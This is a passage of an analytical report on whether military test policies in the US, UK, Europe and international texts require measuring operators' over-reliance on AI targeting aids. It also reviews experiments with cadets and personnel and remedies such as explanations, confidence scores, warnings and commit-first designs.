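| Wrong ones accepted | 3 of 5 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 20 |

Splitting the results by condition, as the framework recommends, shows that the crew accepted 84% of recommendations at dusk, although only 70% were right. This is more informative than the total, but a tester also has to look separately at the wrong recommendations, a step the guidebook's summary does not mention. In daylight, the crew accepted 94% of recommendations and 97% were right, which makes it seem slightly under-reliant. Yet it accepted three of the five wrong ones, the same 60% as at dusk.

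Programmes could also follow the framework using only a questionnaire, because the recommended action refers to measuring trust, and the suggested methods across the 13 concepts include surveys and interviews as well as behavioural tests. A questionnaire would be a poor substitute for watching the crew, since the trust people report does not reliably predict how they behave.

Several of the framework's other concepts would help testers explain a high over-reliance rate. "Boundary awareness" covers whether users know the system's limitations. The framework recommends measuring workload in both normal and abnormal conditions, and checking whether users can still understand the system's information when their workload suddenly rises. It also recommends assessing training on representative users rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. A hand-picked crew that knows the software well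 may catch errors that an ordinary targeting cell would miss.

The framework also suggests evaluating both the users and the system after fielding, because people often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks. A one-week trial could easily miss a crew that gradually stops checking the system's output over three months.

However, the framework is guidance, not binding policy, so a programme can leave all of this out. For situation awareness, it recommends measures beyond users' own reports, but advises programmes not to commit to them without adequate resources. That advice is sensible for a small programme, but it could also become a standard excuse for relying on self-reports alone.

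The guidebook, published in February 2025, also recommends testing for calibrated trust early. Its section on human-machine teaming lists metrics for trust, trust calibration, automation bias and algorithm aversion, which cover both over-reliance and under-reliance. But the guidebook does not define these metrics there, and it cautions that methods for measuring human-machine teams are still evolving. Like the CDAO framework, it is advisory.

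The guidebook's warning about judging a team by its results applies particularly to over-reliance. If an officer approves ten real launchers without opening the video, the mission succeeds, but the officer might have approved ten logging trucks just as readily. The guidebook therefore recommends finding out whether decisions rested on valid reasons. It also describes instruments that measure where the team's attention is focused as essential.

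These metrics are immature, which is a reasonable argument against a detailed requirement for human-machine teams in general. For example, there is no agreed way to measure cohesion between an officer and a computer program. But the argument is weaker against requiring an over-reliance rate, which is simple to calculate on a test range, where testers know what every vehicle is.

### European requirements and a drone case study

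The white paper from the European Defence Agency contains 18 human-factors requirements, numbered HF-01 to HF-18. They cover a lot of ground:

- *Ethics, roles and organisation* (HF-01 to HF-05 and HF-07): these include designing the technology together with the people around it, and a "just culture", which broadly means treating staff fairly when things go wrong.
- *What people should know about the system* (HF-06, HF-08 and HF-18): users should be able to anticipate its behaviour and always know who has control.
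- *Staffing and training* (HF-09 to HF-11 and HF-13): these cover recruitment, assessment and regular practice.
- *Risk analysis and verification* (HF-12 and HF-15 to HF-17): these include modelling difficult scenarios and involving human-factors specialists.
- *Metrics* (HF-14): this covers ways of assessing crews.

None of them calls for a measured reliance rate. HF-13 mentions reliance only as a reason to train operators often enough to stay competent, so a ministry could meet it with a good training schedule. HF-14 comes closer. It recommends reviewing the metrics for *crew resource management*, an aviation term for how a crew communicates, shares work and deals with errors, and adding "novel objective means of measurement". An over-reliance rate would fit that description, but so would the crew's heart rates or the number of radio messages they send.

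HF-12 could also be useful to a tester. It recommends modelling situations in which the human is the system's main backup, including when that person is tired, bored or has lost the connection. Adding wrong labels to these scenarios would make them a good test of over-reliance, but HF-12 doesn't suggest doing so.

It may be unfair to expect more precise requirements. They came from several months of discussion among specialists in law, ethics, engineering and other fields, and the white paper states that this was not a formal process for defining requirements. It also says that testing human-machine teams in every relevant setting would take too much time and effort, and calls for computer models that can predict how teams will perform. Such models might reduce the number of trials, but checking that they predict over-reliance correctly would first require data on real operators. The white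 paper also recommends experimental trials with users, among other methods.

A separate annex by the European Defence Agency illustrates the problem with an invented case. An operator is flying a drone with an explosive charge towards enemy armoured vehicles. She can steer it all the way to the target or let its AI guide the final approach. This is her third time using the AI in the field. Jamming could cut her signal and ruin a manual attack, but dust clouds could confuse the AI, which also cannot tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. She switches to the AI after another operator loses the connection during a manual attack. Her video cuts out when the drone is several hundred metres from the target. A teammate watching through another drone tells her the vehicle is out of action.

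The annex warns that poorly calibrated trust can lead people to monitor a system too little. But it offers no way to tell whether the operator's trust was well calibrated, and the strike's success does not show whether it was. Suppose that under jamming, manual attacks succeed 30% of the time, while the AI succeeds 60% of the time in clear air and 20% in dust. If the dust was thick, relying on the AI was the worse choice, even though the strike succeeded.

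To measure over-reliance in this case, testers would need those success rates and the choices of many operators in each condition. Operators who chose the AI as often in dust as in clear air would be relying on it too much in dust. The over-reliance rate for a target list would need to be adapted here, because these operators have no wrong label to reject.

The annex suggests that the screen could show an estimate of the drone's chance of tracking and hitting its target in the current conditions. This would help operators decide and help testers measure over-reliance. To produce a sound estimate for dust, for example, someone would have to test the drone in dust, and testers could then compare operators' choices with the result. Software updates would complicate this because, as the annex warns, newer versions of the AI may behave differently. An operator whose trust was well calibrated before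 an update may therefore be over-reliant after it, even if the operator hasn't changed.

### The British directive

In a 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence calls the first part of JSP 936 its principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. In that directive, "must" indicates a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

One compulsory requirement comes close to a rule about over-reliance. The Ministry of Defence requires the level of confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". Risk owners decide whether the evidence for that confidence is adequate. The directive deliberately provides no scale of dependability, so it does not specify how much evidence is enough.

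The ministry asks for enough evidence to justify the reliance placed on a system, not for a check on whether operators rely on it too much. A recogniser that suggests where analysts should look would need less evidence than one whose labels go straight onto a target list. This principle is sensible, but actual reliance may differ from the plan. The plan might assume that analysts check every label, while by the third week they check one in ten. A risk owner who compared the evidence with the plan could then approve a system that analysts were relying on far more than the evidence justified.

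The directive also addresses AI that advises an operator. Staff should identify the operator's other sources of information, to understand how much influence the AI may have, and include that influence in the risk analysis. This would show whether an officer has other evidence, such as a video or a radio report, to check the AI's label against, but it would not show whether the officer checks.

Unlike the American manual, the British directive applies to generative AI. It warns that believable but incorrect outputs from language models may mislead operators into poor decisions.

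The directive often uses the word "must", but it is less strict in practice. Its cover note describes the requirements as an ideal end state because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. If some requirements are impossible for a particular kind of AI, teams can adapt the rules after assessing the added risk.

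More detailed guidance exists in the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but it is not currently available to the public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*. The Knowledge Tree is a set of training cards produced with Dstl, the ministry's science and technology laboratory. One public card, AI Knowledge Tree's *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, also discusses how much trust is enough. It draws on an article by Heather Roff and David Danks, who recommend better training, transparent design and continuing evaluation of the system. The card does not suggest measuring how operators rely on the system.

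### Two international texts

International texts also recognise automation bias, but they have less authority than national rules. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative, calls for training so that people who use military AI, or approve its use, understand its capabilities and limits well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, but the Department of Defense listed it among its key policy documents on responsible AI in February 2025.

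A 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons goes slightly further and calls for measures to detect or mitigate automation bias. Detecting it would probably require observing operators. But since the draft requires only one or the other, a government could train its operators as mitigation without checking whether the training worked. The draft also concerns autonomous weapons, so it might not cover a decision-support system that ranks targets for an officer to approve. Governments are still negotiating, and the draft is not binding.

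### Not required, not published or not done?

These documents show what testers have to do, which may differ from what they do. Suppose a public test report states only that officers "expressed confidence" in a recogniser. The testers might not have measured over-reliance because nobody required it. They might have measured it without being required to and kept the figure secret, or planned to measure it but dropped the measurement when the trial ran out of time.

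The Department of Defense manual does not require an over-reliance rate, but a particular contract or test plan could. The list of eight matters is explicitly open-ended, so a tester could add this measure without needing an exception.

It is harder to judge whether results exist but are *not published*, because an outsider cannot tell a secret result from a missing one. Britain's Ministry of Defence has internal sets of assurance questions and a collection of good-practice case studies, and either could include a measure of reliance. The Pentagon has removed its test director's annual reports from the test office's website. Secrecy can be justified. If crews accepted 60% of wrong labels at dusk, for example, an enemy who knew this would put out more decoys then. But a ministry could disclose that it measured over-reliance, and how, without disclosing the rate.

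The evidence that over-reliance is not being measured is indirect. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) listed human-systems integration, including work on human-AI teaming, among the shortcomings in the US Air Force's testing of AI. This suggests the subject was getting too little attention, though the report covers only one service and is now three years old. Cost is another reason to doubt that over-reliance is measured, especially since the cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office.

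Mezzacappa and colleagues did measure soldiers' reliance on AI weapons, in a virtual environment with the same terrain, controllers and systems as a live exercise, so the Army can do this kind of work. But their study was research into methods, not a test to decide whether a system was ready for use. Porter and Fealing's study for the test office also recorded people's choices, but the participants were not service members. Neither study gives an over-reliance rate from the operational test of a targeting system.

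For an American programme, reading the human-machine teaming evaluation plan that the manual requires would be the quickest way to tell these possibilities apart. If the plan contains no measure of reliance, the testers probably never intended to collect one. If it does, an auditor or a congressional committee can ask for the result and for the number of wrong recommendations behind it, since an over-reliance rate of zero means little if the officers saw only two errors.

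## What have experiments found about over-reliance among service members?

Experiments with service members have found less over-reliance than many critics of military AI expect. US Army cadets at West Point switched to wrong AI advice about half as often as comparable civilians. Wrong labels had no clear effect on Australian cadets in a shooting task. Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when the information came from an AI system than when it came from human officers. But the West Point and Australian studies tested cadets in short computer tasks, with advice that was wrong about half the time. People tend to check a system less when it is nearly always right, as a fielded system should be.

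### The aircraft task at West Point

Kahn and colleagues ran the West Point experiment in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey, which typically took 12 minutes. In return, the cadets got a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points.

The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. A guide showed them three features to check: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five practice rounds, which had feedback and no time limit. Ten real rounds followed, each with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the last five, which were harder, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

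In each round, the cadet gave a first answer and then usually received a recommendation from a "team member". The cadet could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied three things about the recommendation:

- *Source*: it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- *Description*: the source had undergone extensive testing and training for these conditions, or was still going through them.
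- *Accuracy*: the recommendation was right or wrong.

These make eight combinations. In a ninth condition, the cadets learned that their team could not reach them, and they went on to the next aircraft without a chance to change their answer.

For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 2022 data from members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task. They selected the 702 people who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

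### How often did cadets follow wrong advice?

Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could see enough to check it. They counted advice as followed only when a participant changed their answer to match it. By this count, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. A statistical model in the same study gave rates about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

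Judging by the study's tables, the two pairs of figures seem to have different denominators. The lower rates appear to be shares of all the easier AI trials, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. Everyone did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI, so the 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier AI trials (236 × 5 × 4/9) and the 702 members of the public about 1,560. The study reports similar numbers, 516 and 1,592.

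About half of the trials should have carried wrong advice. Dividing by that half gives nearly the same rates as the model, which used only trials with wrong advice:

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice (estimated) | 20 of 258 (8%) | 143 of 796 (18%) |
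| Rate from the model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher rates are more useful because they show how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. Cadets did so roughly half as often as the public on either measure. However, the cadets' rate is based on only 20 switches, and the model's 95% confidence interval for it is 4.4% to 12.1%, compared with 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

Even the higher rates are lowered by trials in which people had already made the same mistake as the AI. Relative self-reliance excludes those trials, and the practice rounds allow a rough estimate of it. Cadets were right in 77% of the practice rounds and the public in 52%, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as good as in practice, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon about 10% of their right answers and the public about 35%. The gap between the groups may therefore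 be wider than it appears from the published rates.

### Did cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%. They concluded that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, and that the cadets' training had not made them more willing to accept good advice.

These figures do not support that conclusion, because they appear to count agreement as rejection. If a cadet correctly identifies an enemy aircraft, the AI agrees, and the cadet keeps the answer, the trial counts as rejecting correct advice because the cadet didn't switch. Kahn and colleagues mention selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but that would have left only about half as many trials as they report, so they can't have applied this filter to the totals.

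By this measure, cadets would have "rejected" correct advice in 229 of the estimated 258 trials that offered it (89%), and the public in 718 of an estimated 796 (90%). The measure is odd because a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly, and so never needed help, would score 100%.

The practice scores again allow a rough estimate of the real rates. If 23% of the cadets' first answers were wrong, they had about 59 chances to be corrected by the AI and took about 29, so they rejected correct advice about half the time. The public would have had about 382 chances and taken 78, a rejection rate of about 80%. These estimates are fragile, since a few more or fewer trials with correct advice would change the cadets' rate a lot. But they show that two groups with the same published figure could differ widely in how often they reject correct advice. Recalculating the rate from the trials in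 which the AI and the first answer differed would show whether they do.

This problem does not affect the finding about wrong advice, because people were counted as following it only if they changed their answer. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure of aversion cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

### Did it matter who gave the advice?

Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore found little evidence that cadets defer more to AI than to people. An officer who defers to any confident adviser will still approve wrong targets, but a warning about AI in particular may not help.

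The description of the source mattered more. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the source had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. For the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. (These levels are uncertain, because another table in the study gives overall switching rates about twice as high, but the cadets switch less in both.)

A sentence about testing almost doubled the cadets' switching, although the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see this response as a sign of good calibration. It would be in ordinary life, where testing is a reason to rely on a system, but in the experiment the description had no connection with accuracy. Officers who hear that a recogniser has passed its operational test might similarly rely on it more at dusk, even if it was tested only in daylight.

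### Training, or something else?

The study cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to attend. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample. The cadets were also more likely to have studied science or engineering (59% against 36%) and were much better at identifying the aircraft. The statistical model adjusts for sex, age, practice scores and background in AI, but not for country.

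It can't adjust for the date either, because all the cadets took part in 2025 and all the civilians in 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. But the date could still have affected how participants responded to the advice. In those three years many people began using chatbots and saw them make mistakes, which may have made them warier of AI whether or not they attended a military academy.

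Cadets followed wrong advice less than the public did, even though they scored slightly higher on a general index of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). In the statistical model, this index did not predict who followed wrong advice. On balance, however, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. This belief may affect reliance more than general enthusiasm does, but the model did not include it separately.

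The experiment also has limits as a guide to war. The respondents were cadets, not officers, and no lives depended on their survey answers. The design could not detect errors of omission, because respondents never had a chance to act on their own after the AI stayed silent. The main results come only from rounds in which respondents could check the AI's advice, whereas a targeting officer may have only a few grey pixels to check a label against.

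### Nine countries and a curve

The public sample came from a larger study of 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. The larger study covered the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, along with urban adults in China and Russia.

The main finding was that people's treatment of AI advice varied with their background in AI. Those with the least background were slightly averse to algorithms, those with a little more were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them more likely to over-rely on it.

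There are two reasons to be careful with that idea. First, the researchers did not give people different amounts of AI education, so the curve could reflect other differences between them. Second, their index measured exposure more than knowledge. Experience with AI and familiarity with it each made up two-fifths of the score, and factual knowledge only one-fifth. Just 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the knowledge questions correctly, so the top of the curve provides little evidence about experts.

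The West Point data neither confirm nor contradict the curve. Cadets averaged 0.41 on a similar index, against 0.25 for comparable members of the public, and they followed wrong advice less, which would fit their being further along the curve. But in the combined sample, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The statistical model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could easily have missed a curve that rises and then flattens.

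### Australian cadets and labels on a gunsight

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested a system closer to a recogniser. Their 81 participants, all trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, each played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect a reconnaissance team 500 metres away. In video clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached the team and produced either a weapon, such as a rifle, or a harmless object, such as a camera. Participants aimed with a mouse and could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

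Each cadet watched 12 clips. Some had correct or incorrect labels like those of real recognition software, and others had none. The labels made no difference in the first round, and the researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed the labels. They darkened and blurred the video for a second round with different cadets.

| Label on screen | Correct decisions, clear video (54 cadets) | Correct decisions, blurred video (27 cadets) |
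|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these percentages to one of their two sets of clips, but the percentages probably cover both, because they average out to the combined results.

Labels had no statistically significant effect in either round, but the samples were too small to rule out a sizeable one. Cadets did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones in the blurred video, almost certainly by chance. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent suggests that, compared with correct labels, wrong ones could have lowered accuracy by as much as 11 percentage points or raised it by as much as 5 in clear video, and lowered it by as much as 9 or raised it by as much as 15 in blurred video.

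An unusually shaped camera caused most of the difficulty. When a person in military clothing was wrongly labelled in clear video, the researchers' model predicts that cadets would decide correctly 94% of the time if the person held a rifle, but only 32% of the time if the person held the camera. Cadets would therefore shoot about two in three people holding the camera in these conditions. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the cadets as hesitant to shoot, citing figures of 96% correct for withholding fire and 69% for shooting. Those figures fit the rest of the data better if they mean that 96% of decisions to withhold fire and 69% of decisions to shoot were correct, which would mean that the cadets shot too readily.

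The camera was also the object for which a correct label could have helped most. The published model averages the effect of labels over weapons and harmless objects, so it cannot show whether cadets who saw a correct label on the camera were less likely to shoot. If they were no less likely to shoot, that would be a serious case of under-reliance.

The cadets' accounts differ from their results. For the blurred video, cadets reported a negative effect on their decisions in 45% of responses about wrong labels, and a positive effect in 38% of responses about correct labels. The accuracy figures show neither effect. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake.

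Ignoring the labels was sensible because about half of them were wrong, so it would be unfair to call this algorithm aversion. The researchers had also warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, according to *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an article by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues on the same experiment.

The West Point advice was also wrong about half the time. This gave researchers plenty of errors to study, but neither group of cadets experienced the long run of correct outputs that encourages complacency. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80% of the time.

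### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare (2026)*, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July and included two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

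Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was larger when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume that people will rubber-stamp an AI's targets, without testing whether they do.

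This is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's. But a preference between sources is different from over-reliance. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers approve 70% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 55% of those that an AI proposes. They are more reluctant to follow the AI. But if they also approve 55% of the AI's *wrong* proposals, their over-reliance rate is 55%, and their extra caution has not helped them tell good proposals from bad ones.

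The reluctance is under-reliance only if the AI is at least as accurate as the human officers. Someone who has never seen the system's record may reasonably trust a trained colleague more, especially when many civilians could die.

Wrong strikes can also increase despite a lower approval rate if the system proposes far more targets. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI that generates 50 a day. At the invented approval rates, officers would approve 70 of the human process's targets and about 10,000 of the AI's targets a year. Even if the AI had a lower error rate, it could make many more mistakes in total.

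Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes it as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. Participants did not have a commander waiting for the next target, and they had not spent weeks getting good results from the same software.

### What officers say about trust

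Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied more senior people, but measured their attitudes rather than their behaviour. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. In Lushenko (2026), *AI, trust, and the war room*, each officer read nine descriptions of an invented AI system in a large war and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including the system's precision, its purpose, the number of civilians killed and who regulated it. This method, a *conjoint experiment*, measures how much each feature changes the average rating.

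Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which one original step equals 0.25. Describing the system as having maximum rather than moderate precision raised trust by 0.11, a little under half a step. Using the system to collect intelligence rather than to carry out strikes raised trust by 0.07. Officers also trusted AI more when it was under some human control and when international rules governed it.

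Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that senior officers draw distinctions between systems when they have time to think. But the survey gave them no recommendations, so it could not test whether they would accept a wrong one. The descriptions also told them how precise each system was, whereas an officer using a recogniser at dusk has to notice that its accuracy has dropped. International regulation may be a good reason to support a system, but it does not make a particular label more likely to be right.

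Junior personnel seem to have similarly mixed views. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examined what shapes cadets' trust in AI-enhanced weapons. Kahn and colleagues cite Lushenko's work as evidence that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it.

Attitudes still affect whether a system gets used at all. In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko points out that a lack of trust can slow the approval of targets, which AI is supposed to speed up.

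### Working operators and language models

Experiments that count how often working operators accept an AI's errors are much rarer than surveys. The flight-simulator study of pilots did count errors, but it involved cockpit automation rather than AI that identifies targets. The US Army has not published an over-reliance rate from its study of soldiers with armed robots.

There is even less evidence on language models. The West Point and Australian cadets saw a one-word identification or a short label, which they could compare with a picture in seconds. A language model might give an intelligence officer ten fluent sentences that draw on twenty reports, which would take longer to check. The closest evidence is a randomised trial in which physicians who worked with a language model showed automation bias.

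Researchers cannot easily predict from the cadets' results how officers would respond to a chatbot's summaries. A summary takes longer to check than a label, which should increase over-reliance, but officers who have caught chatbots inventing facts may trust them less than they would trust a recogniser. The West Point measure would also be hard to apply, because an officer who has not read the twenty reports has no initial answer to change. Researchers would instead have to plant false statements in the summaries and count how many the officers repeat in their own assessments.

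## Can training, explanations or warnings replace a measurement of reliance?

None of the common remedies, which are explanations, confidence scores, warnings and training, works dependably enough to replace a measurement of reliance. Each has reduced over-reliance in some experiments, but in others they had no effect or made people reject more good advice. An assessor may be tempted to treat them as evidence that over-reliance is under control, because checking that officers attended a course is much easier than counting the wrong labels they accept. The European annex scores explanations without testing the people who read them, and the 2023 political declaration relies on training to reduce automation bias.

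*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments from the previous ten years. It concluded that explanations often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias, and that getting people to check the AI's output is more promising. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, office decisions and online puzzles, and few of the studies involved military tasks.

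### Explanations

Suppose the recogniser labels a logging truck as a rocket launcher and highlights the part of the image that led to the label. If it highlights a bush next to the truck, the officer can see that something is wrong. But if it highlights the logs, which look like launch tubes, the explanation gives the officer a reason to believe the wrong label. Even when people barely read an explanation, it can make the system seem competent.

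*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people on when explanations help. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could spot the mistake.

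The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but had no clear effect in small or medium ones. In a large maze, checking the route is much less work than solving the maze, while in a small one, solving it is about as easy as checking. Participants who instead saw the route as a written list of directions, which is tedious to follow, over-relied about as much as those who saw no explanation. Paying participants 50 cents rather than one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

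Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so explanations help when checking them takes much less effort than doing the task alone. By that reasoning, a box drawn around a vehicle could help an officer who would otherwise have to search an hour of video. A paragraph explaining why a target ranks fourth out of thirty may help less, because checking it could take as long as ranking the targets without it.

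In the most obvious version of the explanation, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But a real recogniser could mark its mistakes this way only if it could detect them, and its explanation of a wrong label may contain no visible flaw.

Other experiments found that explanations did not help, or did harm. Romeo and Conti describe one where 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heat maps of what the AI had picked out. The heat maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right, and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because readers focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. But the overall differences between groups were not significant. In a personnel-selection experiment with 1,403 participants, explanations did not offset the harm from wrong advice, and complex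 ones added to participants' mental load.

Explanations may also reduce the advantage of expertise. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and people saw only its label, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When the only explanation was written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

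With language models, links to sources may work better than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations increased trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike. Clickable sources made people more likely to rely on correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. An officer reading an AI summary of twenty intelligence reports might therefore benefit more from a link beside each sentence than from a paragraph of reasoning.

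### Confidence scores

An officer can read a score of 90% as the chance that a label is right only if about 90% of labels with that score are right. If the officer considers striking a truck four times as bad as missing a launcher, accepting a "launcher" label is worthwhile only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. At 80%, the expected harms of accepting and rejecting the label are equal (20% × 4 = 80% × 1).

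Although a score of 90% is above that threshold, accepting labels with that score does more than twice as much expected harm as rejecting them if only 60% of them are right (40% × 4 = 1.6, against 60% × 1 = 0.6).

Scores that are accurate on average can mislead in particular conditions. Suppose 1,000 labels have scores near 90%. In daylight, 840 of 900 are right, and at dusk, 60 of 100. In total, 900 of the 1,000 are right, so the scores pass a calibration test even though they are far too high at dusk.

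The officer also has to use the number. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on interface design, showing the AI's confidence helped people agree with it more when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. But showing the system's past performance seemed to make people rely on the AI more even when it was wrong. A banner reading "94% correct this month" on a targeting screen could well have the same effect.

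Giving people feedback on their own trust may not help either. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which 160 students managed simulated missions with uncrewed vehicles. Feedback meant to calibrate their trust did not help them recognise incorrect recommendations.

### Warnings

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes to a language model's advice in a randomised experiment with 400 people:

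- *Reminder*: a sentence at the end told people to verify the advice.
- *Highlighting*: colour marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- *Withheld answer*: the advice gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer.

Participants answered two logic questions and estimated the contents of two jars, such as the number of jellybeans, before and after seeing advice that was often wrong.

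On the logic questions, only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. The other two changes helped people resist bad advice but also seemed to make them follow good advice less, though this drop was not significant. None of the changes improved the balance on the jars. People also took significantly longer when the answer was withheld.

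A reminder takes almost no effort to add, so its partial success is encouraging. But each person received advice only four times, while an officer might see the reminder thirty times an hour. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer.

A stronger warning can make people perform worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified images with simulated AI advice that got worse partway through. Those told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions. Regardless of their instructions, people reported more trust in the advice after it had deteriorated than before.

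The content of a warning may matter too. In a hiring experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly when they learned that it could make errors, but emphasising their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. Reminding officers that they are responsible for a strike may therefore not make them open the video.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

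A *commit-first* procedure makes people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two similar designs, one that delayed the advice for 30 seconds and one that showed it only on request. They analysed data from 199 people, who chose an ingredient to replace in pictured meals in order to cut carbohydrates. The simulated AI missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

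| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Advice shown at once | Commit-first, delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The three designs together cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people without AI still did much better on these meals. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the effect of commit-first alone is uncertain. Participants also had to choose a replacement ingredient, and over-reliance on the whole decision fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change. One version that showed the advice immediately also displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but this did no better than a plain explanation.

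The three designs seem to have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Across all meals, people found the main source of carbohydrates about equally often with these designs (57%) and with advice shown at once (56%), so if they did better when the AI was wrong, they probably did worse when it was right. A rough calculation suggests that their accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%.

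The effect on user acceptance is less clear. Participants rated the three designs as significantly more complex than advice shown at once. Romeo and Conti write that people also trusted the simpler designs more and preferred them, but neither difference was significant in the original experiment. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is more worrying for anyone who chooses a design by asking users.

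In a targeting cell, the main drawback would be lost time. A 30-second delay for each of thirty recommendations an hour would take 15 minutes of that hour. Commit-first, which requires officers to enter their own answer before seeing the AI's, is also hard to apply to a ranked list, since an officer cannot rank thirty targets before seeing the software's ranking. A busy officer could enter "truck" every time to reach the AI's answer, and the log would still record the procedure as followed.

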